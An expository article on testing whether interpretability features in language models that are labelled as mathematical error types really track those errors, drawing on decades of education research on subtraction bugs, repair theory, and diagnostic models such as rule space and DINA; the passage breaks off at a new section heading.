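# Validating interpretability features against known taxonomies of mathematical errors

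## What it means for a feature to track an error type

The correct answer to 408 − 384 is 24. A student who borrows for the tens column without reducing the hundreds column gets 124, and a student who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger gets 184.

| Procedure | Ones | Tens | Hundreds | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 − 4 = 4 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 24 |
| Borrow without reducing the next column | 8 − 4 = 4 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 124 |
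| Smaller digit from larger | 8 − 4 = 4 | 8 − 0 = 8 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 184 |

A teacher can use an answer key to mark 124 and 184 wrong, and a taxonomy of errors, like those education researchers have compiled over decades, to name the procedure behind each answer. Neither tool shows what happened inside a language model that wrote 124.

Interpretability researchers identify features in a model's internal activity and label them by what they represent, such as French text or a request the model should refuse. These labels are hard to check because there is seldom an independent standard for what a given feature should represent. Catalogues of mathematical errors might supply one. If a researcher claims that a feature tracks the subtraction error of borrowing from a column without reducing it, the catalogue's definition of that error determines which wrong answer it produces on each problem, and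 the researcher can compare the feature's activity with those answers.

### Features and how researchers find them

A language model splits text into tokens (words, parts of words, digits) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token position has a vector of numbers called the hidden state. Each layer adds to this vector through an attention component, which brings in information from other positions, and a small network called an MLP, which transforms the information already there.

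Single entries of a hidden-state vector often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features, which are directions or learned units in the hidden states that they claim stand for something nameable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a stricter definition, under which a feature must both predict a concept and causally affect how the model expresses it. Researchers often call every unit that a method finds a feature, in which case the causal effect still has to be tested.

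A probe, a small and usually linear classifier, is the most direct way to find a direction. The researcher collects hidden states with known labels, for example whether the solution contains the borrowing error, and trains the probe to predict the label. The researcher therefore has to know in advance which property to label.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. Its encoder maps a hidden state x to a longer list of activations, z = ReLU(Wx + b), where W and b are learned and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Its linear decoder reconstructs the hidden state as x̂ = Dz + c, so each entry of z sets how much of one column of D is added. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second, the sum of the activations weighted by λ, pushes most of them to zero. After training, someone names a given unit by looking at the texts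 on which it is active. Researchers dispute how far SAE features reflect the model's own units. A transcoder also has sparse activations, but it is trained to predict the output of a component, typically an MLP, from that component's input, so its features describe a computation rather than a static state.

Researchers test whether a feature affects the model's behavior by intervening while the model runs. Ablation removes the feature, which can be done by setting an SAE unit's activation to zero or, for a direction w, by subtracting the part of x that lies along w. Steering adds or amplifies the feature by replacing x with x + αv for some direction v and strength α.

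AUROC is a common measure of how well a feature matches a label. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose a feature's activation is 5, 3 and 1 on three solutions with the borrowing error, and 4 and 0 on two solutions without it. The solution with the error scores higher in four of the six pairs that match a solution with the error against one without, so the AUROC is about 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If the negatives are correct solutions, a high AUROC may mean only that the feature separates wrong from right, but if they are solutions that end in 184, the feature has to separate one error from another.

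### Malrules, misconceptions and slips

A malrule is a consistently applied wrong procedure that yields a predictable wrong answer. Older work calls it a bug. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) held that attributing a bug to a student means predicting both which problems the student will get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers. They would not accept that a bug existed until it generated the answers to an entire test.

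The standard is strict because people who know the right procedure still make unsystematic mistakes, called slips. A student who understands borrowing but once fails to cross out the 4 also writes 124. Distinguishing this slip from the malrule requires the student's answers to more problems.

A misconception is the mistaken belief or understanding supposed to lie behind a malrule. Brown and VanLehn thought that bugs reflect mistaken beliefs, but a procedure is weak evidence of any particular belief. Before they had a formal theory, they composed several "bug stories" for each bug, each a plausible account of how a student might have acquired it. One story, which they take from Young and O'Shea, is that students who borrow in every column may have seen only examples that required borrowing and concluded that it is an essential part of subtraction. The students' answers fit the procedure, but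 they would fit a different story about its origin equally well. Inferring a belief from a procedure is even less reliable with a language model.

Datasets do not always distinguish misconceptions from malrules. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions from Eedi, a benchmark whose wrong options carry "misconception" labels. One question asks for the solution of 2n + 3 ≤ 3n − 7, and the label for the wrong option 2 ≤ n describes the student as using the same operation instead of the inverse. This is something the student does, so it is closer to a malrule. "Error type" is the neutral term for any category in a taxonomy, whether a single malrule or something coarser.

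### Three questions about one feature

Suppose a feature is active at the end of a written solution to 408 − 384 that gives 124, and someone proposes calling it the "borrowing error feature". That name could stand for three different claims.

If the feature marks that an answer is wrong, it should also be active on 184 and on 5 + 8 = 16, and inactive on 24.

If the feature tracks which error was made, it should be inactive on 184 and active wherever the same malrule is applied to other numbers. For example, it should be active on 263 as the answer to 305 − 142, where the correct answer is 163 and subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column gives 243.

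Does it help produce the error? Then a model that was about to write 124 should behave differently once the feature is gone.

A good result on one of these does not imply a good result on the others. Kavuri and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of six models with two separate sets of labels, one for whether an answer option is correct and one for which of 23 misconceptions a wrong option reflects. The misconception probes reached 41 to 47 percent accuracy, while always naming the most common category would give under 10. The correctness probes reached 74 to 79 percent, but always answering "wrong" would give 75, because three options in four are wrong. On a measure that weights right and wrong options equally, the correctness probes scored moderately above chance. The misconception probes were given only wrong options, so their accuracy does not measure whether they can tell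 an error from a correct answer.

The misconception probes did nearly as well, at 40 to 45 percent, when the model had read only the question, without any answer options. Kavuri and colleagues consider this consistent with models encoding which errors a question tends to produce, but they allow that part of the signal may come from properties of the question that correlate with certain errors. For example, a probe that detects an inequality and has learned which mistake is common on inequalities can predict the error type without detecting any error.

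Probe accuracy doesn't show whether a feature helps produce an error. Barez and colleagues stress that a hidden state can contain information that later layers never use, and Kavuri and colleagues make no causal claim for their probes. Barez and colleagues suggest testing a feature for necessity (does ablating it remove the behaviour?), sufficiency (does activating it alone produce the behaviour?) and specificity (does it affect that behaviour and not others?). Malrules make the sufficiency and specificity tests unusually sharp because each one implies a specific wrong answer. If steering changes 24 to 317, the intervention has probably just damaged the model's arithmetic. If it changes 24 to 124, and 163 to 263 on the other problem, the feature has produced the exact errors its label predicts. Ablation is harder to interpret when nothing changes, since the model may have a second route to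 the same answer.

### Reading an error and making one

A model can read the answer 124 in a student's work, as a tutoring system does, or write the answer itself. When it reads the answer, the error is already in the text, so a feature can at most register the error or affect the model's judgment of it. When it writes the answer, the hidden states of most interest come before the answer exists, and they need not follow the order in which a student works. A student subtracts from right to left, but a model that writes 124 without showing its working has to settle the hundreds digit no later than the other digits.

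There is evidence that checking a sum and computing one draw on different parts of a model. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models short word problems with a written sum, such as 5 + 8 = 16, and a closing statement on whether the solution was valid. They then traced which components determined the models' judgments. Detection relied heavily on attention heads in the lower to middle layers that check whether the numbers written in the solution superficially match, while the models computed sums mainly in higher layers. The check therefore ran before the model had fully worked out the answer. Adding activations from the higher layers back into the lower ones made the models much better at detecting errors. The study used single-digit additions and models of at most 3.8 billion parameters, so other tasks and models may differ. But a feature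 found in such a checking circuit would plausibly mark that two written numbers disagree, and it would carry no information about how a model produces a wrong number.

Models tend to correct an error less often when it appears in their own reply than when the same error appears in the user's message. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors in each position and counted how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is one minus the ratio of the success rate for errors in the model's reply to the rate for errors in the user's message. A model that recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message but only 28 of the same 100 in its own reply has a blind spot of 65 percent. The average across 14 open models was 64.5 percent. Tsui also averaged the difference between hidden states in the two conditions at the last token of the error. In the two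 model families tested, steering along this direction made models correct errors in their own replies. A feature found on student work may therefore behave differently on the same text in the model's own reply.

Errors planted in a model's reply are convenient, but they are a doubtful substitute for errors the model makes itself. Tsui took errors that models had generated and left uncorrected, and showed them back to the models as if a user had written them. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent, though they may not have known how to fix some of the rest.

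*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) deals with native errors directly. It uses two probes on the hidden states, one to predict the answer the model will give and one to predict the true answer, and counts a disagreement between them as a predicted error. On arithmetic inside step-by-step solutions, detectors of this general kind were right 80 to 90 percent of the time in the later layers. They detect only whether the answer is wrong. If the two probes returned 124 and 24, an analyst with a taxonomy could name the malrule by comparing the numbers, even if the model had no feature for borrowing.

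In *MALRULELIB*, Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026) give models one wrong answer from a student and ask what the same student would answer next. A model that predicts the student's next wrong answer, such as 124, has made no mistake. A feature that helps it do so may be specific to imitating a described student, and may play no part when the model gets a subtraction wrong without being asked to imitate anyone.

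### What a mechanical check covers

A program can label errors in arithmetic and algebra, which is much of their appeal. It can check whether borrowing without reducing gives 124 for 408 − 384, whereas two annotators may disagree about whether a passage is flattering. Chen and colleagues wrote 101 documented malrules as programs, each paired with the correct procedure, so the software gives both answers to a problem and the steps that lead to them. It also chooses the digits so that the malrule can affect the answer. This matters because on a problem like 489 − 384, no column needs a borrow, and all three procedures in the table above give the correct answer, 105.

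Even when the digits are chosen carefully, an answer can fit more than one explanation. Chen and colleagues illustrate borrowing without reducing with a second problem, in which a store has 561 items and sells 526. The malrule gives 11 − 6 = 5, then 6 − 2 = 4, then 5 − 5 = 0, so the answer is 45 instead of 35. But a student who takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column gets 6 − 1 = 5, 6 − 2 = 4 and 5 − 5 = 0, which is also 45. The two malrules agree whenever the digits in every column that needs a borrow differ by exactly five, because ten minus five is five. The program's label is correct for the work it generated, but someone who finds 45 in a real student's notebook or a model's output cannot infer the label from the answer alone.

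Written steps help distinguish the two malrules, because one shows 11 − 6 and the other shows 6 − 1. A student's steps are good evidence of the procedure used, but a model's steps are more text, which may not match the computation that produced the digits. A feature that is active on 45 can't be matched to either malrule until someone tests it on a column where the digits differ by something other than five.

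## How education researchers catalogued mathematical errors

Researchers were listing children's wrong procedures long before anyone wrote them as programs. In 1926 G. T. Buswell listed pupils' "bad habits" in arithmetic, including always borrowing from the leftmost column, regardless of where the borrow was needed. A teacher can look for a habit described this way, but must work out by hand which answers it would produce. In the 1970s John Seely Brown and Richard Burton began writing such habits as programs that could answer any problem, so that each answer could be compared with the student's digit by digit.

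### A skill as a network of procedures

*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) described how the BUGGY system works, a year before Brown and Burton's best-known account of it. BUGGY represents a skill as a "procedural network". Each node is a subprocedure, such as adding up a column or writing a digit in the answer, and links show which subprocedures use which others. Running the whole network does the sum correctly. The nodes also hold faulty versions of their subprocedures, on average two or three for each correct one. The program can switch in a faulty version, a small edit called a bug, and run the network again. To diagnose a student, it tries the bugs singly and in combination on the problems the student has done, and keeps those that reproduce the student's answers.

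In one addition bug, the student never clears the carry. On 328 + 917, the student correctly adds 8 and 7 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 2, 1 and the carried 1 to get 4. The student then adds the same carried 1 again in the hundreds column, getting 3 + 9 + 1 = 13 and an answer of 1345 instead of 1245. A child who keeps track of carries on their fingers could make this error by forgetting to fold the fingers down again.

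A single fault can appear in several skills because skills share subprocedures. Brown and colleagues describe a boy whose teacher thought for much of a school year that his arithmetic was random. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the carry digit and forgot the units digit. On a word problem that required adding 2975 and 1828, he answered 3191 instead of 4803. Working from right to left, he wrote 1 for 5 + 8, 9 for 7 + 2, 1 for 9 + 8, and 3 for 2 + 1. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too. He made the same mistake in multiplication, writing 4 for 8 × 6.

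Inferring a bug from a student's answers is harder than it looks in these cases. On 15300 − 9522, the bugs in BUGGY's subtraction network give more than twenty different wrong answers, and two bugs can give the same one. In a game made by Brown and colleagues, teachers set problems for a simulated student and tried to name its bug. One team saw the answer 13 to 17 + 5 and decided that the student was adding the carry back into the column it came from, so the 12 from 7 + 5 became 3. This rule fitted the other problems they tried. The program then tested them on 21 + 39, where the rule gives 51 but the simulated student answered 15. Adding all the digits regardless of column gives 13 for 17 + 5 and 15 for 21 + 39.

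### Compound bugs and slips

Burton's later program, DEBUGGY, applied the method to large numbers of real tests. It combines single bugs from a database into sets, because many students have more than one. VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, gives the example of a student who mishandles borrowing across zeros and who also, when the two digits in a column are equal, writes that digit instead of zero. This student writes 24 as the answer to 34 − 14. Bugs can also interact with the rest of the procedure in ways that are easy to miss. In 251 − 47, the tens digits differ until borrowing turns the 5 into a 4, and the student then writes 244 instead of 204.

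Slips are harder to deal with. DEBUGGY can accept a set of bugs that does not match every answer on a student's test, but if a student makes enough slips, no pattern stands out. VanLehn reports its verdicts on 1,013 tests from a study called Southbay:

| DEBUGGY's verdict | Tests |
|---|---|
| No errors | 98 |
| Slips alone | 198 |
| A set of bugs | 340 |
| Could not be analysed | 377 |

Of the 717 students whose errors were not all slips, the program found bugs for 340, slightly under half. VanLehn attributes most of the undiagnosed cases to too many slips. Some students also changed bugs during the test, and "a non-trivial amount of truly puzzling behavior" remained. A bug catalogue therefore covers a large part of children's wrong answers in subtraction, but far from all of them.

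DEBUGGY cannot discover new bugs, so the researchers used it as a filter. It removed the students whose errors known bugs could explain, and human analysts searched the remaining students' work for systematic errors. When they found a new bug, they wrote it as a program and added it to the database, which had grown to 103 bugs by the end of the Southbay study. This work is slow and has to be repeated for every new skill. Andersen, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics*, object that variations specified by hand do not scale to new procedures or to misconceptions nobody has seen before. Their system infers from a student's answers how the student has wrongly combined basic skills. Other later work takes a statistical approach, estimating how probable each malrule is.

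### Repair theory

Students could get subtraction wrong in endless ways, but most of these errors never occur. To explain why students have these particular bugs, Brown and VanLehn proposed that bugs arise when a student who is missing part of a procedure gets stuck and improvises.

Brown and VanLehn's model begins with the correct procedure, written as a set of rules, and deletes one. The deletion stands for something the student never learned or no longer remembers. The model then follows the remaining rules until one requires an impossible action, such as taking one away from zero. Brown and VanLehn call this an impasse. A computer program would typically stop here, but a student usually finds some way to carry on, which they call a repair. The student might skip the impossible step, do it to a neighbouring digit, go back to the last point where there was a choice, swap two digits, or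 give up on the problem. A set of "critics" then rejects repairs that would look wrong even to the student, such as one that leaves a blank in the middle of the answer, and those that remain are the predicted bugs.

In 408 − 109, the student cannot take 9 from 8 and has to borrow from the tens column, where the digit is 0. If the student is missing the rule for borrowing from a zero, they apply the ordinary borrowing rule instead, which requires them to reduce 0 by one.

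| What the student does at the zero | Ones | Tens | Hundreds | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct procedure: borrow from the 4 through the zero | 18 − 9 = 9 | 9 − 0 = 9 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 299 |
| Skip the reduction, but still add ten to the 8 | 18 − 9 = 9 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 309 |
| Reduce the next digit to the left instead | 18 − 9 = 9 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 209 |
| Go back to the ones column and swap the digits | 9 − 8 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 301 |
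| Go back to the ones column and write zero | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 300 |

The last two rows each take two repairs, because going back returns the student to 8 − 9 with nothing borrowed, which is a second impasse. Researchers have observed all four bugs in students. A student who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column also gets 301, but 305 − 142 can tell this bug apart from the others. The borrow in that problem comes from a 3, so a student who gets stuck only when borrowing from a zero correctly answers 163, while one who always subtracts the smaller digit answers 243.

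Some bugs need no repair because the student never reaches an impossible step and so never notices a problem. For example, a student who is missing the rule for continuing the borrow into the next column changes the 0 to 9, leaves the 4 alone and writes 399.

A theory with enough repairs and critics could fit any list of bugs. Brown and VanLehn tried to prevent this by requiring that any repair be available at any impasse, so a repair added to explain one bug also affects what the theory predicts at every other impasse. For example, some students who run out of digits in the bottom number keep subtracting its leftmost digit, and get 4323 for 7654 − 31. Producing this bug requires a repair that moves right to find a usable digit. But the same repair, applied to a zero that needs reducing, would have the student reduce the column that was supposed to receive the borrow. Nobody has seen a student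 do this, so the model needs a critic to block it.

### What the theory predicted and what it missed

The 1980 version of the theory generated 33 procedures: 21 known bugs, 10 bugs that nobody had observed, the correct procedure, and one "star-bug", Brown and VanLehn's name for a procedure so odd that expert diagnosticians think no student will ever follow it. When they first tested the theory, in September 1979, only 16 of the 33 were known bugs, so students had confirmed several predictions within three months. The theory's weak point was coverage, since it accounted for fewer than a quarter of the 89 bugs then in the catalogue. Brown and VanLehn could raise the number to 43 by letting any of nine conditions, such as a zero at the top of a column, interrupt the procedure and cause an impasse. They left this out of the theory because they had picked the conditions to suit the data, which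 made the conditions almost as ad hoc as the list of bugs itself.

VanLehn's 1983 model, Sierra, replaces the deleted rules with an account of learning. Sierra works through a sequence of lessons and generalises from the examples, sometimes wrongly. This can explain the bad habit Buswell recorded. Every curriculum VanLehn knew of introduced borrowing with two-column problems, in which the next column to the left is also the leftmost column. A student who learns to borrow from the leftmost column gets all of these problems right, but then answers 365 − 109 with 166 instead of 256. VanLehn developed the theory further in a 1990 book, *Mind Bugs*.

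By 1983 VanLehn was comparing the model's predictions with 1,147 tests, made up of the Southbay tests and 134 from a smaller study. DEBUGGY had found bugs in 375 of them, 76 different bugs in all. The model predicted 49 bugs, including 25 of the 76. Seven of the other 24 were star-bugs. So about half of the predictions were right, but the model did not predict 51 of the observed bugs, or two thirds.

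The 25 bugs the model generates include the most common ones, such as subtracting the smaller digit from the larger and the two borrowing bugs behind 309 and 209 in the table. The model missed a whole family of errors in columns with a zero on top, including answering N to 0 − N (as in 0 − 3 = 3), which turned up 43 times. It does much worse at predicting all of a student's bugs together. It predicted only 11 of the 134 combinations of bugs that DEBUGGY found in the tests. VanLehn points out that this measure is harsh on a model that generates fewer than half of the individual bugs, because missing one bug means missing every combination that contains it.

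The model's output also led to the discovery of bugs that people had overlooked. VanLehn and two other analysts had examined the tests thoroughly and were confident that few bugs, if any, remained to be found. VanLehn then added 44 bugs to DEBUGGY's database so that it could recognise more of what Sierra produced, and ran the students' tests again. Six of the new bugs appeared, two of them in seven tests each. Another, Only-Do-Units, appeared in one test. In 1980 Brown and VanLehn had classified a procedure with almost the same name as Only-Do-Units as a star-bug, because they thought no student who could borrow perfectly would be unable to move on from the units column. If the two procedures are the same, Brown and VanLehn were wrong to rule it out.

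### How long a bug lasts

Students sometimes switch from one bug to another, which Brown and VanLehn called bug migration. Researchers had at first assumed that a student's bug, like one in a computer program, stays until someone removes it, and Brown and VanLehn recall that their first reaction to data suggesting otherwise was "shock and disbelief". Repair theory offers a natural explanation. A student who is missing a step will get stuck in the same place each time, but may use a different repair to get past it. A student who thinks of a repair, uses it for one test and then forgets it may use another a few days later, while one who memorizes the repair may show the same bug after several months. A student who improvises a new repair at each impasse changes bugs within a single test.

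The theory also restricts which bugs can replace each other. A student who skips the reduction at a zero, and so writes 309 for 408 − 109, may later switch to reducing the next digit to the left, which gives 209. Under the theory, the student should not switch to the bug that gives 399, because it comes from a different gap in the procedure and involves no impasse.

VanLehn tested how stable errors are by giving 67 students two tests on consecutive days with no teaching in between. Each problem on one test closely matched a problem on the other. VanLehn analysed the results by hand because DEBUGGY finds only bugs that last for a whole test.

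| Pattern over the two days | Students |
|---|---|
| No errors on either test | 3 |
| Correct procedure, with slips | 32 |
| Same bugs on both tests, with slips | 3 |
| Same impasses, but different repairs | 12 |
| Impasses that appeared or disappeared | 13 |
| Could not be analysed | 4 |

Of the 28 students whose bugs or impasses VanLehn could identify, only three had errors that stayed the same apart from slips, although the others often kept some bugs while changing others. The 12 who varied their repairs behaved as repair theory predicts. The 13 whose impasses came and went did not, because the theory attributes impasses to gaps in knowledge, which should not appear or disappear overnight. The sample is small, and VanLehn admits that a human analyst, unlike DEBUGGY, may hope to find bugs that confirm the theory. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the older view that every error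 is either a stable bug or a slip. A label that assigns a malrule to a student may therefore be correct for one test but not for another taken the next day.

### Malrules in algebra

Researchers made similar catalogues for other skills. VanLehn mentions 68 bugs in adding fractions, 57 in adding and subtracting signed numbers, and several dozen in solving simple linear equations. The last group comes from Derek Sleeman, who called them mal-rules. In *Mis-generalization*, Sleeman (1984) describes one large class, in which the student follows a correct rule but omits a stage or replaces it with something inappropriate. For example, moving a number to the other side of an equation without changing its sign turns x + 3 = 10 into x = 13. Doing the same with a term in x turns 3x = 2x + 5 into 5x = 5, which gives x = 1 instead of x = 5. Sleeman notes that altering rules in this way would also generate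 many mal-rules that no one had observed, a problem that repair theory shares.

In 1982, Marilyn Matz described many algebra errors as reasonable extrapolations from rules the student knows. Someone who has learned that 2(a + b) = 2a + 2b may write (a + b)² = a² + b², as if squaring also distributed over addition. *How students learn mathematics*, a study of first-year secondary boys at a school in Singapore, used Matz's list of errors. Distributive, cancellation and associative errors were the most common, and the study attributes many of the errors to pupils misapplying rules they did not properly understand.

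Such lists don't show how often each error occurs. Stephen Payne and Helen Squibb found in 1990 that the frequencies of algebra malrules are heavily skewed, with a few common and many rare, and that they differ from school to school. Subtraction errors are also skewed. In VanLehn's data, smaller-from-larger was the only bug in 103 of the 375 tests with bugs, the next most common diagnosis accounted for 34, and 99 of the 134 combinations occurred just once. Schools would be expected to differ if malrules depend on the examples that students happen to meet, as VanLehn's explanation of the leftmost-column bug implies. Anyone using a catalogue as a standard will therefore find plenty of examples of a few entries in real student work and almost none of the rest. A program such as Chen and colleagues' MALRULELIB can generate as many examples as needed, but some of them may show errors that hardly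 any students make.

### Whether a malrule is a misconception

In *Misconceptions Reconceived* (1993), John Smith, Andrea diSessa and Jeremy Roschelle argued that what researchers call misconceptions are often sound knowledge used outside the range in which it works. For instance, the belief that multiplying makes a number bigger is true of whole numbers above one but fails for 0.5. They objected to treating each entry in a catalogue of errors as a defective piece of knowledge that teaching ought to remove. If they are right, students need to learn where an idea applies, and teachers should not try to eliminate it, because students will need it later.

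The subtraction work itself supports this. Richard Young and Tim O'Shea, whose model VanLehn discusses, suggested that the bug 0 − N = N comes from addition, where a student learns that N + 0 = N and 0 + N = N. The first rule still works when the student applies it to subtraction, since N − 0 = N, but the second gives errors such as 0 − 3 = 3. The student's knowledge of addition is correct, and this is one of the common bugs that VanLehn's model failed to produce. A malrule can even work well for a long time. *An Analysis of Thought Processes during Simplification of an Algebraic Expression* cites Erlwanger's 1973 description of a pupil who completed a self-paced course using malrules that mostly led to correct answers.

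A catalogue of errors loses little of its usefulness if the causes of those errors are disputed. VanLehn writes that bugs are "only a notation for systematic errors and not an explanation". For example, the entry for answering 3 to 0 − 3 predicts that a child with this bug will answer 33 to 50 − 23. Researchers can test that prediction without knowing whether the child makes the error because of a rule from addition, because of a repair, or for some reason no one has thought of.

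Brown and VanLehn linked bugs to mistaken beliefs, and VanLehn's *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* defines bugs as "small, local misconceptions", which makes that disputed link part of the definition. Brown and VanLehn's *Towards a Generative Theory of Bugs* describes their catalogue more carefully, as an "extensional, ad hoc theory". The catalogue accounts for a student's errors as combinations of bugs from a fixed list, and the language for writing those bugs was deliberately open-ended.

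An entry in such a taxonomy is best understood as a description of behaviour. Even when the description is exact, any claim it makes about the mind, such as that the student stores the procedure as a unit, is open to dispute. Repair theory gives one reason for doubt. It holds that the gap in the student's knowledge is what persists, and that the bug is only one of several ways to work around it.

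The same could be true of a language model. Suppose a feature marks the point where a borrow meets a zero and the model has no way to continue. The feature might then be active on 309, 209, 301 and 300 alike. If a researcher scored it against the label for any one of those bugs, with the other three as negatives, it would look useless, and the researcher might take it for a general signal that the answer is wrong. The answer 399 would help to distinguish an impasse feature from a general error signal, because it is also wrong but, on Brown and VanLehn's account, involves no impasse.

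## How diagnostic tests infer which error a student is making

A researcher can use a catalogue of malrules to predict what a student with a given malrule will write. A diagnostic test is used to infer the malrule from the student's answers, but some problems can't separate two malrules because both give the same answer. On 561 − 526, for example, borrowing without reducing the next column and taking the smaller digit from the larger both give 45. A small change in the numbers is often enough to separate them. On 562 − 526, where the correct answer is 36, the first malrule gives 46 and the second gives 44.

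### How much one answer is worth

Because students slip, an answer of 184 to 408 − 384 is evidence of smaller-from-larger but doesn't prove it. Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence. Suppose a teacher has narrowed the possibilities to this malrule and borrowing without reducing, and considers them equally likely. Suppose also, to take round numbers, that a student with either malrule gives the answer it predicts 90 percent of the time and the other malrule's answer 2 percent of the time. If the student writes 184, the probability of smaller-from-larger becomes

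(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 0.98.

If the student writes 45 on 561 − 526, each malrule makes that answer 90 percent likely, so the probability of each malrule is 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5. The teacher still cannot tell which malrule the student is using, and twenty more problems of the same kind would not help.

An uninformative problem can look informative when the starting odds are uneven. A teacher who starts out thinking smaller-from-larger is three times as likely as the other malrule will still think so after seeing the answer 45. The teacher may then report a diagnosis with 75 percent confidence, despite having been just as confident before the student answered.

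A student who gives a wrong answer may also know the right procedure and have slipped. Suppose 80 percent of the class subtract correctly, 10 percent have each of the two malrules, and a student who subtracts correctly writes 184 by accident once in a hundred times. After one answer of 184, the probability of smaller-from-larger is 90 percent and the probability of a slip is 8 percent. If a second answer fits the same malrule on a problem that separates the two malrules, the probability of smaller-from-larger rises to more than 99 percent, provided that slips on different problems are independent.

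Lee and Corter applied this reasoning to whole tests in 2011. They used Bayesian networks, which link many possible bugs to many problems through conditional probabilities. *A Cognitively Diagnostic Modeling Approach to Diagnosing Misconceptions and Subskills* (Elbulok, 2021) describes their results on subtraction tests that VanLehn had collected from 520 Californian pupils in the third to fifth grades. Four networks agreed with the pupils' known bugs 83 to 99 percent of the time. The best, at 97 to 99 percent, used the specific wrong answers and included the underlying skills. These figures overstate how well the networks diagnose bugs if they count absent bugs as well as present ones, as overall agreement normally does. Most pupils don't have most bugs, so a network that never diagnosed a bug would also agree with the record much of the time.

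### The Q-matrix and rule space

Most diagnostic tests record only whether each answer is right or wrong, and aim to find out which skills a student lacks. The test designer writes down which skills each problem requires in a table called a Q-matrix, with one row per problem, one column per skill, and a 1 wherever the problem requires the skill. Elbulok gives this example, taken from a well-known set of fraction problems:

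| Problem | Find a common denominator | Borrow | Subtract numerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/3 − 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/4 − 3/8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6/7 − 4/7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first problem requires borrowing because it becomes 20/12 − 9/12, and 9 is larger than the 0 in 20.

Kikumi Tatsuoka, who collected those fraction data, wanted a method that could find erroneous rules even when students didn't follow them perfectly. *A Probabilistic Model for Diagnosing Misconceptions By The Pattern Classification Approach* (Tatsuoka, 1985) contrasts this method with deterministic artificial intelligence programs such as BUGGY. Her rule-space model represents each student as a point. In the version in her later book, one coordinate is the student's overall ability, θ, and another, ζ, measures how unusual the student's pattern of right and wrong answers is for someone of that ability.

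On a test with five subtraction problems that require borrowing and five that don't, one student might miss exactly the five that require it, while another misses five scattered across the test, including some of the easiest. Their scores are the same, but ζ separates them because the second student's pattern is much more unusual. Tatsuoka's method calculates where a student who followed a given rule perfectly would fall, treats slips as scatter around that point, and assigns each real student to the most probable rule.

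A rule-space analysis can also start from the Q-matrix and assign students to patterns of mastered and missing skills, as Gierl, Leighton and Hunka describe in *Exploring the Logic of Tatsuoka's Rule-Space Model for Test Development and Analysis*. Tatsuoka (1986) sorted students' answers to a 38-item fraction addition test into 34 groups of misconceptions drawn from an earlier analysis of errors. Like DEBUGGY, the method detects errors that someone has already described.

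Right-or-wrong scoring cannot distinguish errors that produce wrong answers on the same problems, and no statistical method can fix this. Suppose one student borrows by adding ten to a column but does not reduce the next column. Another subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, which turns negative differences into positive ones. Both students get answers that are too large whenever a problem requires a borrow, and both get every other problem right. They therefore have identical score sheets on any subtraction test, however long, and fall on the same point in rule space, so telling them apart requires looking at what they wrote.

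### The DINA model

The most widely used model built on a Q-matrix is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". The "and" means that a student must have every skill a problem requires. Write α_ik = 1 if student i has skill k and 0 if not, and q_jk for the entry in row j and column k of the Q-matrix. Then

η_ij = the product over all skills k of α_ik^q_jk,

where 0⁰ counts as 1, so that skills the problem doesn't require have no effect. η_ij is 1 if student i has every skill that problem j requires, and 0 if even one is missing. The probability of a correct answer is

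P(correct) = (1 − s_j)^η_ij × g_j^(1 − η_ij).

When η_ij is 1, the probability that student i gets problem j right is 1 − s_j, where s_j is the slip parameter, the chance that a student with all the required skills gets the problem wrong. When η_ij is 0, the probability is g_j, the guessing parameter, which is the chance that a student who lacks a required skill gets it right anyway. *Applying Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Mechanics Concept Inventories* (2024) defines g as covering guessing "or other factors", and one such factor is a malrule that happens to give the right answer.

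Researchers usually estimate s and g from the data, but this example of a diagnosis uses fixed values. Suppose s is 0.1 and g is 0.2 for all three fraction problems, and a student gets 5/3 − 3/4 wrong and the other two right. The student could have any of eight combinations of the three skills, which the problems sort into four groups.

| Skills the student lacks | Combinations | Probability of wrong, right, right |
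|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Borrowing only | 1 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648 |
| Common denominators, perhaps borrowing too | 2 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.144 |
| Subtracting numerators, perhaps others too | 4 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032 |

If all eight combinations are equally likely to begin with, the probability that the student lacks only borrowing is 0.648 / 1.145, or about 57 percent. More problems would raise that probability. Test designers still use this method. For example, the *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026), a physics test, uses DINA to report which learning objectives a student has met.

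The result depends on the accuracy of the Q-matrix. If the designer overlooks the borrow in 5/3 − 3/4, the model will attribute the wrong answer to a slip or to the lack of a skill that the student has.

### Models that include misconceptions

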